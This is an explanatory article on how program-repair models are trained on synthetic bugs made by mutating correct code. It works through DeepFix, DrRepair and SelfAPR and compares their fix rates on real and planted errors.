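# Training program-repair models on synthetic bugs: how the data is built and what the fix rates show

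## The repair task and why its training examples are manufactured

Automated program repair uses software to correct faults in other software. Researchers have built repair systems from hand-written templates, search procedures and constraint solvers, and since about 2016 a growing number have trained neural networks instead. These networks, called repair models, take faulty code and write corrected code. They learn from pairs of faulty and corrected programs, but real pairs are hard to collect in the numbers that training needs. Many researchers therefore start with working programs, damage them on purpose and train the model to undo the damage. A small deliberate change, such as swapping an operator or deleting a brace, is called a mutation. A fault that a rule or a model puts into correct code is called a synthetic bug.

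Small models that learned largely from mutations have fixed only a modest share of the bugs people really make. *DeepFix* (Gupta, Pal and colleagues, 2017) fully repaired 27% of the broken student programs it was tested on. The strongest systems of 2026 score much higher. They are coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. They start from very large networks already trained on enormous amounts of ordinary code, although some also train on planted bugs. Many other systems fall between these two groups. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) sorts 66 systems built on large language models, from single prompts to agents.

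### What a repair model has to do

*A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) defines repair formally. The definition starts with a faulty program P and a specification S (in practice, usually a test suite) that P violates. A set of edit operations turns P into many variants, and repair means finding a variant P′ that satisfies S and lies within a distance ε of P. Setting ε to 0 reduces the task to checking whether P was already correct, while removing the bound lets the system discard P and write a new program. A small ε assumes that experienced programmers mostly write code that is nearly right.

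The work divides into three steps: deciding whether the code is faulty, finding the place that has to change (localisation), and writing the fix. Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, fit all three into one expression. For a piece of code s, their model chooses a location ℓ and an edit ρ with probability

p(ℓ, ρ | s) = p(ℓ | s) × p(ρ | ℓ, s)

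and one of the values that ℓ can take means "there is no bug here". Plenty of research covers less than this. Zhang and colleagues found that the vast majority of learned systems assume that the true location is known. That makes for a fair comparison between fix-writers, but it leaves out a step that can sink everything after it. Systems that do their own localisation often rank statements by test behaviour: a statement that failing tests execute and passing tests mostly skip is a suspect.

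Faults also differ in what exposes them. A compiler rejects some programs before they run, and *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* (2024) lists syntax errors, type errors and undefined variables among the causes. Beginners make many such errors. *Automated Correction for Syntax Errors in Programming Assignments using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bhatia and Singh, 2016) reports syntax errors in 34% of the submissions collected from an online course. Other faulty programs compile and run but give a wrong answer, which only a test or a user reveals.

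How far a fix can be trusted depends on the checker, meaning the parser, compiler or test suite that passes or fails a program. A compiler needs no extra work and can check any code. Tests take effort to write and cover only some of the possible inputs, so a change that passes them, called a plausible patch, may still be wrong. A parser is a weaker checker than a test suite. One student in Bhatia and Singh's data had written `recurPower(base,exp-=1)`, which Python does not accept, and the model's top suggestion led to `recurPower(base,exp-11)`, which parses but does not compute the power the exercise asked for.

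Five collections of faulty programs recur in the experiments:

- The DeepFix student programs are 6,971 C programs from an introductory course that fail to compile, and, as *FixEval* (2022) points out, they come without tests.
- *Defects4J* holds 854 real bugs from 17 open-source Java projects, each with a test that fails before the fix and passes after it.
- PyPIBugs, which Allamanis and colleagues assembled, holds 2,374 small real bugs from the version histories of Python packages.
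- *QuixBugs* consists of 40 programs in both Python and Java, each with a defect on one line.
- SWE-bench takes 2,294 tasks from problem reports on 12 Python projects, and a system has to edit the whole project so that its tests pass.

### How a network learns to write a fix

Before large language models, much of the work on learned program repair used methods from machine translation, with faulty code as the source language and fixed code as the target. These sequence-to-sequence models take in and output tokens, the small units that make up a program. For example, `if v >= limit:` becomes `if`, `v`, `>=`, `limit` and `:`. Programmers invent names freely, so no fixed list of whole words can cover them all. Many systems therefore split rare names into more common pieces, so that `SetHeightValue` might become `Set`, `Height` and `Value`. The model represents each token as a vector, a list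 of numbers adjusted during training.

The model has two halves. An encoder reads the input tokens in order and produces a vector hⱼ for each position j, which carries information about the token and what came before it. A decoder writes the output one token at a time, and each choice depends on the input X and on the tokens already written:

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, X)

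Early models compressed the whole input into one fixed-length vector before decoding, which works poorly for a program of several hundred tokens. With attention, the decoder scores every input position at each output step t, turns the scores into weights aₜⱼ that sum to one, and uses the weighted average of the encoder states, cₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼhⱼ, to represent the input. Gupta and colleagues plotted these weights for a C program with a missing closing brace. Much of the weight lay near the faulty line, but some lay on a line far above it, where the unmatched brace opened.

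The model's error is usually measured by cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −ln p over every token of the known fix, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the right line is `if v > limit:`, the damaged line has `>=`, and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to copying `>=` and 0.2 to writing `>`. The `>` token then adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the loss. If training raises the 0.2 to 0.9, the token adds only about 0.11. An optimiser goes through the pairs of damaged and fixed code, adjusting all the network's weights slightly each time to lower the total loss. The loss can't be computed without a known fix, so training depends on the supply of these pairs.

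Gupta and colleagues call token-level accuracy "much too relaxed" for repair, since one wrong token spoils the fix. If a model predicted each token correctly 98% of the time, independently of the rest, it would get a ten-token line right about 82% of the time and a 200-token program right about 2% of the time.

Given a new program, the trained model has to search for a probable output. In the example above, always taking the most likely next token would copy the bug. Beam search instead keeps several candidates. At each step, it extends each of its k partial outputs by every possible next token and keeps the k most probable results. With k = 2, both `if v >= limit:` and `if v > limit:` can still be candidates at the end of the line. A test suite can then reject the unchanged line and accept the repaired one.

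The recurrent networks described so far read token by token, so a link between line 4 and line 13 has to survive every step in between. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, connects tokens directly. Each layer recomputes every token's vector as a weighted average over all the tokens, with a weight from token i to token j proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where q and k are vectors of length d that the network derives from the two tokens. A separate signal marks each token's position. This is called self-attention because it applies attention to the program's own text. Distant tokens are now one step apart, and hardware can process all positions of a training example together, which made far larger models practical. However, the number of attention weights to compute grows with the square of the program's length. Cross-entropy and beam search work as before, and a transformer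 still needs pairs to learn repair from examples, just as a recurrent network does.

### Why real pairs are scarce

The obvious source of training examples is version control, where programmers save each change to a project as a commit with a short message. A researcher can search for messages that mention a fix, treat the code before each commit as faulty and the code after it as corrected, and collect thousands of pairs. But this method also picks up changes that don't fix bugs.

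Programmers seldom commit a fix by itself. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues had four people label each changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects, and accepted a label when at least three agreed. They estimated that only 17% to 32% of all the changes corrected the bug. Much of the rest was tests and documentation, which a researcher can drop by file type. Within production code the share was 66% to 87%, which is the relevant range for training a repair model. Even there, between an eighth and a third of the edits in a supposed fix would teach the model something else, such as how to tidy up nearby code. Cleaning the data by hand doesn't fully solve the problem, because the labellers actively disagreed on about 11% of lines.

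Confirming that a commit fixed a bug requires running the old version and seeing a test fail, but old versions often do not build. Tufano, Oliveto and colleagues (2017), in *There and back again*, examined 219,395 saved versions of 100 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation. On average, 38% of a project's saved versions still compiled. The main obstacle was dependencies, the outside libraries that a project downloads when it builds, some of which were no longer available.

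Many bugs are never recorded. Allamanis and colleagues conjecture that programmers fix the vast majority of small slips, such as a wrong variable or a flipped comparison, while testing on their own machines. Those fixes leave no record, so nobody can check this directly, but the researchers' own search shows how few small bugs can be found in public code. They crawled the accessible repositories of 285,000 Python packages for commits in which one small edit of a listed type was the only code change in its file. This gave about 9,000 candidates. One of the three researchers reviewed them and kept 2,377, and three more were dropped because of parsing problems. The yield was low partly because the filter was strict; a looser one would have let in more bugs but also more irrelevant changes.

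Code that does not compile is even rarer in commit history, because programmers have little reason to commit it. The DeepFix programs exist because an online tutoring system captured students' submissions, but the broken ones come without fixes. *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (2020), which reuses the collection, reports 37,415 programs that compile and 6,971 that do not, and makes its training pairs by corrupting the ones that compile. *FixEval* describes a similar imbalance in a set of Python snippets from GitHub, with 38,000 faulty snippets, 3 million without bugs, and no pairing between them.

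Careful curation produces clean pairs, but slowly. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) began with 357 bugs and has since grown to 854. Its maintainers prune unrelated edits from each fix by hand. Just, Jalali and Ernst wrote in 2014 that researchers commonly resort to seeded faults because real ones are so hard to extract and reproduce. A training set is much larger. Allamanis and colleagues trained one of their comparison models on a million functions with randomly inserted bugs, about 400 times the number of real bugs in PyPIBugs.

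### Making the pairs by damaging correct code

One way around the shortage is to train without faulty programs. Bhatia and Singh trained a separate recurrent network for each assignment, using only submissions that parsed, so that it learned which tokens tend to follow which. Given a submission with a syntax error, their system feeds the network the code before the error, then inserts the predicted tokens or replaces the student's tokens with them. It accepts a change if the result passes the syntax check. This fully repaired 31.69% of 14,203 submissions. But the method relies on the Python parser for the approximate location of the error, and the parser reports no error when a program runs but gives the wrong answer.

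Damaging a correct program supplies the answer to all three steps of repair at once: whoever made the change knows that the code is now faulty, where the fault lies and what stood there before. Take a Python function that counts the values above a limit:

```python
def count_above(values, limit):
    n = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > limit:
            n += 1
    return n
```

The function returns 1 when called on the list 3, 5, 7 with a limit of 5. Three mutations give three training pairs. In each pair, the input is the whole function with one line altered, and the target output is the original line.

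| Mutation | Altered line in the input | Target output | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a colon | `if v > limit` | `if v > limit:` | The parser rejects the program |
| Swap an operator | `if v >= limit:` | `if v > limit:` | The call returns 2 |
| Swap a variable | `return v` | `return n` | The call returns 7 |

The untouched function is useful too, because pairing it with the answer "no bug" trains the model to leave correct code alone. The supply of buggy examples is nearly endless, since every function can be damaged in many places. Allamanis and colleagues show one short snippet to which their rules can make 63 different edits. Not every edit creates a bug, though. For ordinary numbers, rewriting `v > limit` as `limit < v` produces an equivalent mutant, a mutated program that behaves exactly like the original.

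The technique is much older than neural repair. Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing as a student in 1971 to check whether a test suite would detect a bug. The tester plants small faults, one per copy of the program, and runs the suite on each copy. A copy counts as killed if it fails at least one test, and the suite's score is the share of copies killed. Suppose the only test of `count_above` uses the values 3 and 7 with a limit of 5. It kills the copy that ends in `return v`, which returns 7 instead of 1. It misses the copy with `>=` because neither value equals the limit, so the suite lacks a boundary case.

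Repair researchers adopted the mutation rules more or less directly. Allamanis and colleagues trace their operator swaps and changed constants to mutation testing, including the practice of altering only a few common values such as 0 and 1. A planted fault is useful to a tester if it reveals a gap in the tests, even if no programmer would have made that mistake, but a repair model has to learn from planted faults what real mistakes look like.

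The other half of the idea came from language modelling. BERT, a transformer from 2018, was trained to restore hidden words in ordinary text, which needed no labelling because the original text supplied the answers. In ELECTRA, a later variant, a small network replaces some words with plausible alternatives and a larger one learns to spot the replacements. Allamanis and colleagues point out two differences between ELECTRA and their own system. Edits to code must follow the programming language's rules, so a substituted variable must exist at that point in the program. ELECTRA's training is also preparation for other tasks, whereas their model is used directly to find real bugs after training on synthetic ones.

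In pretraining, it hardly matters whether the corruptions resemble errors people make, because later training on the real task can make up for the difference. A repair model trained only on mutations has no such later training. Herbold and colleagues, comparing seeded bugs with mined ones, say that seeded bugs carry no risk of noise but that it is questionable whether they represent real bugs. The first claim is slightly too strong, because some mutations don't change what the program does and so aren't bugs.

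## A complete system worked through: DeepFix

DeepFix dates from 2017, and later systems have scored much higher. *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model* (2025) lists one with a full-repair rate of 78.8%, against 27% for DeepFix. DeepFix is still a good system to work through because it is small, Gupta and colleagues described every stage of it, and they tested it on both real and planted errors.

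DeepFix deals with errors that stop a program from compiling, such as a missing brace, a stray comma or an undeclared variable. Most repair tools of the time dealt with programs that compile but give wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues compared compilation errors to mistakes in grammar. They break the rules of the language whatever the program is for, so one network should be able to learn to fix them across many exercises. Bhatia and Singh had trained a separate network for each exercise.

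### Making the training pairs

The programs came from an introductory C course at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur. They covered 93 exercises, from simple arithmetic to sorting and dynamic programming. Students worked in a web-based tutoring system that saved snapshots of each attempt at regular intervals, so unfinished and broken versions survived (Das, 2016, *Prutor*). Gupta and colleagues kept programs of 100 to 400 tokens so that training would fit on one machine with a single graphics processor. For the test, they took only one broken program per student per exercise to avoid counting near-copies of the same mistake.

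DeepFix counted a program as correct if it compiled. Some of these programs may well have printed the wrong answer, but that does little harm when the network only has to learn what compiles.

The broken programs had no known fixes, and Gupta, in *Deep Learning for Bug Localization and Program Repair*, a later thesis, calls labelling large numbers of them "a daunting task". So the researchers studied the students' broken programs and wrote mutation rules to imitate what they saw. *DeepFix CS*, an attempt to move the system from C to C#, lists the rules for typing errors:

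- delete a parenthesis, brace, comma or semicolon
- duplicate a parenthesis, brace or comma
- replace one piece of punctuation with another, such as a semicolon with a comma, or `);` with `;)`

A separate set of mutations removed variable declarations.

DeepFix put faults in up to five statements of each correct program. Suppose the faults are on lines 3, 7 and 12. The first training pair has the program with all three faults as its input and the correct line 3 as its target. The second pair has the program with line 3 repaired as its input and the correct line 7 as its target. The third has the program with lines 3 and 7 repaired and the correct line 12. The target is always the correct version of the first faulty line remaining. DeepFix also included undamaged programs, with the word "fixed" as the target, so that the network would learn when to stop.

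The DeepFix developers used at most 500 correct programs per exercise, to keep the network from favouring any one exercise. Gupta, Kanade and Shevade (2018) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Programming Language Correction* that this produced about 160,000 labelled examples for each training run. That is not much more than the minimum of 100,000 that the developers recommend on their project page at the Indian Institute of Science.

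DeepFix reports five training and test runs. In each, the researchers set aside about a fifth of the exercises, trained the network on damaged programs from the rest, and tested it on broken student programs from the held-out exercises. The network never trained on solutions to the exercises it was tested on, so it could not succeed by memorizing what a typical solution looked like.

### What the network reads and writes

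DeepFix replaces each name the student invented with one picked at random from a fixed pool, using a new mapping for every program. It also replaces every whole number with the token `NUM` and all quoted text with `STR`. The statement `total = total + 5;` might become `name7 = name7 + NUM ;` in one program and use a different name in the next. This shrinks the vocabulary to 129 tokens and keeps the network from relying on habits such as using `i` as a loop counter. The mapping is reversible, so the system can restore the student's names afterwards.

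A typical program in the collection has about 200 tokens, too many for the network to rewrite without a mistake. Gupta and colleagues therefore put a line number in front of every statement and had the network output only one line number and one new statement. A variant of the line number marks an insertion before or after an existing line, and a line number followed by nothing marks a deletion.

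The encoder and decoder are recurrent networks with attention, each with four layers of 300 units. The units are gated, which means they learn how much of the earlier input to keep as each new token arrives. The network represents each token as 50 numbers and processes the program's tokens in reverse order, as was common in translation systems of the period.

DeepFix contains two of these networks. One restores missing declarations, which requires identifying the undeclared variable. The other handles all remaining errors, where names hardly matter, so every name in its input is replaced with the token `ID`. This simplification improved validation accuracy by up to 5%. DeepFix runs the two networks in parallel and combines their results in each round.

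### Repairing one line at a time

The paper's main example is an 18-line program that prints a table of powers. The student has forgotten the brace that should close the `main` function after line 13:

```c
 4  int main(){
        ...
13  return 0;
14  int pow(int a, int b){
        ...
18  return res;}
```

GCC, the compiler used in the experiments, reports an error on line 18, where it expected another declaration or statement before the end of the file. GCC allows one function inside another, so it parses `pow` as part of `main` and detects no error until the file ends. A student or repair system that relies on the message will look five lines too low. Bhatia and Singh's method, for example, would assume everything up to line 18 is correct and try to continue from there.

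DeepFix reads the whole program and does not use the compiler's message. It outputs the line number 13 and the statement `return NUM ; }`. The system then replaces `NUM` with the 0 from the old line 13 and swaps the new line into the program. The result compiles, and the repair is finished. While generating this fix, the network gave relatively little attention weight to the body of `pow`, which has no bearing on the missing brace.

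Many programs contain several errors, so DeepFix works in a loop. In each round, the network proposes a change, and a checker applies it and compiles the program. The checker is lenient, accepting any change that doesn't increase the number of compiler error messages. The network then receives the updated program and proposes another change. The loop ends when the program compiles, when the network outputs "fixed", when the checker rejects a proposal, or after five rounds.

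The first round removed 4,447 of the 16,743 error messages that the student programs produced, and the other four rounds together removed 919. One reason the later rounds removed so few is that DeepFix stops working on a program after a single rejection, because the same network would give the same output for the same input. If its fix for line 5 is rejected, it never gets to the missing semicolon on line 9. Gupta and colleagues wrote that their 2018 system avoids this weakness by trying its next-best edit after a rejection. They also noted that DeepFix has to write out a whole line to change one token, and must copy the rest of the line correctly.

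### Real errors and planted errors

Gupta and colleagues ran two tests. The first used the students' own broken programs. For the second, they took up to 100 correct programs from each exercise and broke them with the same kind of mutations they had used for training.

| | Real student errors | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 6,971 | 9,230 |
| Average length in tokens | 203 | 206 |
| Error messages per program | 2.4 | 3.4 |
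| Fully fixed | 1,881 (27%) | 5,185 (56%) |
| Partly fixed | 1,338 (19%) | 1,534 (17%) |
| Error messages removed | 32% | 63% |

DeepFix fully repaired programs with planted errors about twice as often as real student programs. The programs in the two tests were almost the same length, and those with planted errors produced more error messages each, so neither length nor the number of messages explains the difference. The remaining explanation is that the kinds of error differed. Gupta and colleagues also concluded that their training data did not reflect all the errors that students make. In December 2017 they changed the generator to remove a bias towards particular mutation rules, and then reported a rate of 33.4% on the real programs.

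*Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* breaks down the real errors by type. In 48% of cases the compiler expected a symbol or expression that was missing, and in 33% it found an undeclared name. DeepFix's mutations target these two groups. The remaining errors, roughly a fifth, were conflicts between types or declarations (5%) and a mixture of others (14%). One such error is enough to keep a program from being a full success.

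Compiler messages are only a rough guide to causes, though. *Evaluating Automated Program Repair Techniques using Introductory Programming Course Datasets* (Nakamura, Kondo and colleagues, 2022) shows a student's line containing `&n &m`, which is missing a comma. GCC reports that the operands of `&` have the wrong types. DeepFix's mutations include missing commas, even though the message looks like a type error. Conversely, a misspelt variable gives the same "undeclared" message as a missing declaration, but the mutations removed declarations and never misspelt a name.

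Gupta and colleagues give one example of an error that was out of reach. Some students tried to copy an array by writing `b = a;`, which C does not allow. The repair needs a loop that copies the elements one by one:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) b[i] = a[i];
```

Deleting punctuation or declarations never produces this error, so the network had no examples of it. The researchers also judged the repair too complicated for the network to write. Making a training pair would require a more complex mutation that finds a copying loop in a working program and collapses it into a single assignment.

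Results from a second university suggest that DeepFix depended heavily on its original setting. Nakamura and colleagues retrained it on programs from three groups of students, mainly from education, pharmacy and law, and it fixed 12.8%, 8.3% and 10.1% of the broken programs. Between 36% and 51% of the error messages in these groups fell outside the four kinds most common at Kanpur, compared with 13% at Kanpur itself. The mutations may therefore have been a poor match for the new errors. But the new training sets were also much smaller, with between 3,834 and 7,339 correct programs compared with 46,500 in the Kanpur collection, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Unfamiliar errors can't fully explain the low fix rates, because DeepFix also failed on a missing closing brace much like one it had repaired in a Kanpur program.

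### Why most tokens can be right and the fix still wrong

The researchers knew the correct fix for each planted error, so they could compare the network's output with it token by token. In the first round of repair, the network got 87% of the tokens right but only 65% of the complete fixes, where every token had to match, including the line number.

This line of 12 tokens shows what a single mistake can do:

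```c
while (count < limit) count = count + 1;
```

The network can get 11 of the line's 12 tokens right and still produce a broken program. If the closing parenthesis is missing, the line does not compile. If the network writes `limit` in place of the second `count`, the line compiles, but the loop never ends because each pass sets `limit` one higher than `count`.

The 65% figure is much higher than the token accuracy would suggest. If each token had an independent 87% chance of being right, a 12-token fix would be entirely correct with probability 0.87¹², or about 19%. The mistakes must therefore cluster, so that most fixes contain none and the failed ones contain several.

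| Length of the correct fix | Number of fixes | Tokens correct | Complete fixes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 tokens | 3,105 | 90.0% | 72.4% |
| 10 to 15 tokens | 3,994 | 88.2% | 66.8% |
| Over 15 tokens | 2,131 | 80.3% | 50.6% |

In the middle row, 11.8% of the tokens were wrong, all of them in the 33.2% of fixes that failed. If those fixes were of average length for the row, about 36% of their tokens were wrong, or about four in a 12-token line. Longer fixes failed more often, but far less often than they would have if mistakes were independent. At 80.3% accuracy per token, independent mistakes would leave only about 3% of 16-token fixes entirely correct, whereas 50.6% of the network's fixes of that length or more were correct.

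Much of the clustering probably comes from errors in the line number, which the decoder writes before the statement. If the line number is wrong, the decoder will usually write a version of that line's statement, and most of the tokens will differ from the correct answer.

Most of the failures also came from choosing the wrong line. The network picked the correct line in 7,262 of the 9,230 programs, or 79%. The other 21% were bound to fail, and 35% failed in total. Once the network had the right line, it wrote exactly the right statement about 83% of the time. Improving localisation would therefore have helped more than improving the statements it wrote, at least on planted errors.

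The correct line was often among the network's other candidates. With beam search, it was in the top five in 87.5% of cases. Gupta and colleagues suggested that such a list could help programmers even without a fix. The repair loop did not use the list and stopped after one rejected proposal.

None of these measurements exists for the real student errors, because there was no known answer to compare with.

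### Why the system had to forbid deletion

Deleting `b = a;` from the student's program would let it compile, but `b` would never receive the values the student wanted to copy. Deleting the offending line is the easiest way to remove many compile errors.

Training did not particularly encourage harmful deletions, since the network's targets came from working programs. But DeepFix needs to be able to delete lines, because sometimes the error is a stray brace on a line of its own. A checker that only counted error messages would accept a harmful deletion if it removed the errors, and the program would go into the results as fully fixed. Gupta and colleagues therefore made the checker also reject any change that fails to preserve the names and keywords in the original statement. A line containing only a brace has neither, so DeepFix can still remove it.

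As the paper describes it, the rule can reject a correct repair and accept a wrong one. If a student declares `count` and later types `coutn`, the right repair replaces `coutn` with `count`. The rule would reject this repair because it removes the name `coutn` from the line. Declaring `coutn` as a new variable would pass because it leaves the faulty line unchanged. The program would then compile, but with two variables where the student meant to have one.

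A case from *DeepFix CS*, a C# version of DeepFix, shows that a program can compile without being correctly repaired. The original program declared an array of ten numbers and then tried to use it as a two-dimensional array. The network added the missing dimension, and the repaired program compiled. But the network had also changed every number in the program to 0, so the array had no elements and the loop that should have filled it stopped before its first pass. The test counted this as a success, one of 15 in 2,000 cases. All 15 involved the same kind of error, which the network could fix by adding a comma. The low total is weak evidence about DeepFix itself, because *DeepFix CS* carried over only the punctuation mutations and trained on 3,870 examples, far fewer than the recommended minimum.

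The 27% for real programs therefore means that the repaired programs compiled and passed the checker's safeguards. It doesn't show how many did what the student intended. Ahmed, Kumar and colleagues later built TRACER, another system for beginners' compile errors, to produce repairs close to those the students themselves made. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ComBench* that the DeepFix test programs can't be used to compare a system's repairs with human ones, because they have no human-written fixes.

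Li and colleagues' test set contains 200 compile errors from four large C and C++ projects, each with the developer's repair. GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, got the code to compile in 73% of cases, but only 41% of its patches both compiled and preserved what the program was meant to do.

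## Writing mutation rules and filtering what they produce

DeepFix's mutations covered punctuation and missing declarations, but roughly a fifth of the errors in real student programs were of other kinds. Building broader training data requires deciding which correct programs to mutate, which rules to use, how many changes to make per program, how often to apply each rule, and which results to keep. All of these decisions, including how to filter the results, affect the mix of errors the model learns from.

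### Rules based on counts of real errors

Michihiro Yasunaga and Percy Liang built DrRepair, described in *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback*, to fix code that does not compile. Before writing any rules, they compared compiler errors from experienced developers, the DeepFix students, and a model that translates pseudocode into C++.

| Error | Developers | Students | Translation model |
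|---|---|---|---|
| Missing symbol or expression | 9% | 48% | 35% |
| Undeclared name | 62% | 33% | 31% |
| Conflicting type or declaration | 9% | 5% | 18% |
| Other | 20% | 14% | 16% |

Missing symbols and expressions made up nearly half of the students' errors but less than a tenth of the developers', so rules tuned to beginners would train a model on the wrong mix of errors for professional code. Yasunaga and Liang wrote four families of rules to cover all three sources. Each rule makes one deletion, insertion or replacement.

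| Family | What it changes | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Operators and punctuation | `return 0; }` becomes `return 0; } }` | 0.3 |
| ID-type | Types such as `int` | `string tmp;` becomes `char tmp;` | 0.5 |
| ID-typo | Names | `int a, b=0, m, n;` becomes `int a, m, n;` | 0.15 |
| Keyword | Keywords and library calls | `if (n >= 0)` becomes `while (n >= 0)` | 0.05 |

The generator draws one to five rules for each program with these probabilities, allowing repeats, and applies them one after another. A Keyword change therefore appears in 5% of programs with one change and in about 23% of those with five (1 − 0.95⁵).

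The error counts motivated the probabilities, but the two match only loosely. ID-type changes make up half of the total, although type conflicts averaged only 11% of errors across the three sources and undeclared names 42%. Part of the gap arises because the families don't correspond one to one with the compiler's messages. For example, deleting `int` from `for (int i=0; i<n;)` is an ID-type change, but the compiler reports an undeclared name.

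The generator then compiles each damaged program and keeps only those that fail, because DrRepair needs a compiler message for every example. Changing `if` to `while`, for instance, usually leaves a program that compiles, unless the `if` has an `else`. That program may well be wrong, but the compiler can't detect the error.

The correct programs in the main training set were the DeepFix programs that compile. For pre-training, Yasunaga and Liang collected 310,000 C++ programs from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They report making about 50 damaged versions of each program and getting about 1.5 million examples. Fifty versions of each would be 15.5 million, so the reported figures don't match and can't be used to work out how many versions the filter rejected.

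The extra training raised the share of student programs fully repaired from 66.4% to 68.2%. It helped far more with errors that were rare in the main training data. In the pseudocode collection, one message about a missing initialiser accounted for 2.1% of the training errors, and accuracy on it rose from 50.1% to 93.0%.

DrRepair takes the program and the first compiler message as input, then chooses a line and rewrites it, for up to five rounds. In one example, a program declares `char tmp, a, b;` on line 5 and uses the size of `a` on line 9. The compiler reports an error on line 9, but the fix is to change `char` to `string` on line 5. To help the network connect the two lines, Yasunaga and Liang linked every occurrence of the same name in the program and the message. The links raised the repair rate from 62.5% to 66.4%. A version that linked every token to every other reached 66.0%, so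 the choice of links made little difference.

### Testing the rules against each other

Yasunaga and Liang also compared mutation rules. They damaged the same DeepFix programs in three ways, trained the same networks on each set, and tested them on the real student programs.

| Source of training errors | Types of compiler error produced | Fixed without compiler messages | Fixed with messages | Fixed with messages and links |
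|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrRepair's rules | 156 | 34.0% | 62.5% | 66.4% |
| DeepFix's rules | 113 | 24.2% | 50.5% | 54.5% |
| Random token deletion | 170 | 30.1% | 49.4% | 53.0% |

DrRepair's rules gave the highest fix rate with every network. Random deletion produced the most types of error, yet the full network trained on it had a fix rate 13 percentage points lower than the same network trained with DrRepair's rules. Yasunaga and Liang conclude that their rules produce a more useful distribution of errors. The kind of edit may matter too. A model trained only on deletions practises only putting code back, so it never learns to remove a stray brace or change `char` to `string`. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

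Comparing the networks with and without compiler messages gives the clearest evidence that testing on synthetic bugs can mislead. On held-out planted errors, the network without messages repaired 70.8% of faulty lines, and the network with messages repaired 70.9%. On real student programs, the network without messages fully fixed 34.0%, against 62.5% for the other. Part of the drop from 70.8% to 34.0% reflects the change of measure, because repairing one line is easier than repairing a whole program. But both networks were scored the same way on each test, and removing the messages lowered the score by 0.1 points on planted errors and 28.5 points on real ones. Testing only on planted errors would therefore have suggested that compiler messages were almost useless. Yasunaga and Liang suggest that, without messages, the network learns superficial patterns in the synthetic data.

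### Rules that reverse the edits to be learned

Mutation-testing rules are meant to imitate programmers' slips. Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *SelfAPR*, started instead from the edits they wanted a model to learn and wrote rules that do the opposite. Their system repairs Java programs that compile but fail a test. It has 16 rules, including these:

| Damage to the correct program | Edit the model practises |
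|---|---|
| Delete a statement | Insert a missing statement |
| Copy in a similar statement from nearby | Delete a superfluous statement |
| Remove one part of a condition | Add a missing check |
| Remove the `if` around a statement | Put a statement under a condition |
| Replace a variable with another of a suitable type | Choose the right variable |

Another rule applies several small changes to one statement to make some examples harder. Many rules reuse code from the same file or method so that the buggy version contains names that exist in the project.

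The choice of correct programs was more unusual. Instead of collecting code from many unrelated projects, Ye and colleagues damaged an old version of the project they wanted to repair. Their main example is a bug in Closure, a JavaScript compiler, which a developer fixed in October 2013 by adding a check to a condition:

```java
if (provided != null)                              // faulty
if (provided != null || requiresLevel.isOn())      // fixed
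```

A model that has never seen `requiresLevel.isOn()` is unlikely to write it. The faulty method did not exist in the January 2010 version of Closure, but another method contained the complete condition. Removing the first half of that condition produced a training pair in which the model had to restore the missing check. The 2013 bug was missing the second half, but the model still learned that the two checks belong together. SelfAPR fixed the bug, which no earlier learned system had done.

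Ye and colleagues applied the rules to old versions of all 17 projects in *Defects4J*, with 327,194 lines of code and 25,812 tests. They kept a damaged program only if it differed from the original, duplicated no other example, and failed to compile or failed a test. This gave 1,039,873 examples, of which 631,015 failed to compile and 408,858 failed a test. Before training, they dropped the examples with plain syntax errors, such as a missing semicolon, because all the *Defects4J* bugs are in code that compiles.

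Along with the code, the model receives a marker for a compile error or test failure, the type of error, the message, and the name of the failing test. In one *Defects4J* bug, the program crashes because it tries to get the class of a null array element. The test fails with a `NullPointerException`, and the model adds the missing null check.

SelfAPR correctly fixed 110 of 818 real bugs (13%) when it was told which line to change, and 67 (8%) when it had to find the line itself. It fixed none of the 420 bugs that need edits in more than one place. Ye and colleagues counted a fix as correct only if it passed both the developers' tests and automatically generated ones. If a fix differed from the developer's, two of them also compared the two versions before counting it.

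The researchers then removed parts of the training data or input and counted fixes again on 388 of the bugs, with the location given.

| Version of SelfAPR | Bugs correctly fixed, of 388 |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 65 |
| Without examples from the project under repair | 45 |
| Without compiler and test messages | 56 |
| Trained only on test failures | 59 |
| Trained only on compile errors | 34 |

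Training examples made from the project's own older code account for 20 of the 65 fixes. Some of that effect could come from the amount of data, because leaving out Closure, for example, removes 234,244 examples, over a fifth of the total. But some fixes suggest that the content of the examples also matters. One bug in a mathematics library needed a rewritten `for` loop, and the exact corrected line appeared more than 300 times in examples made from a version five years older.

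Compile errors were less useful examples than test failures, but adding them still raised the total from 59 to 65. The model learns from them which names and types it can use at a given point in the program.

Ye and colleagues also rewrote the mutation rules of Allamanis and colleagues for Java and ran them on the same 17 projects. Those rules change operators, variables and fixed values but never delete or move whole statements. The resulting model fixed 17 of the 388 bugs. Besides using different rules, it had no test messages and fewer than half as many training examples as SelfAPR. The missing messages can't explain most of the gap between the two models, though, because SelfAPR fixed 56 bugs without them.

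More training examples of one kind of bug did not always mean more repairs of that kind. The largest group of fixed bugs involved conditions that were too strict or too loose, although the mutation rule for these produced relatively few of the training examples.

### Equivalent mutants and what a test can prove

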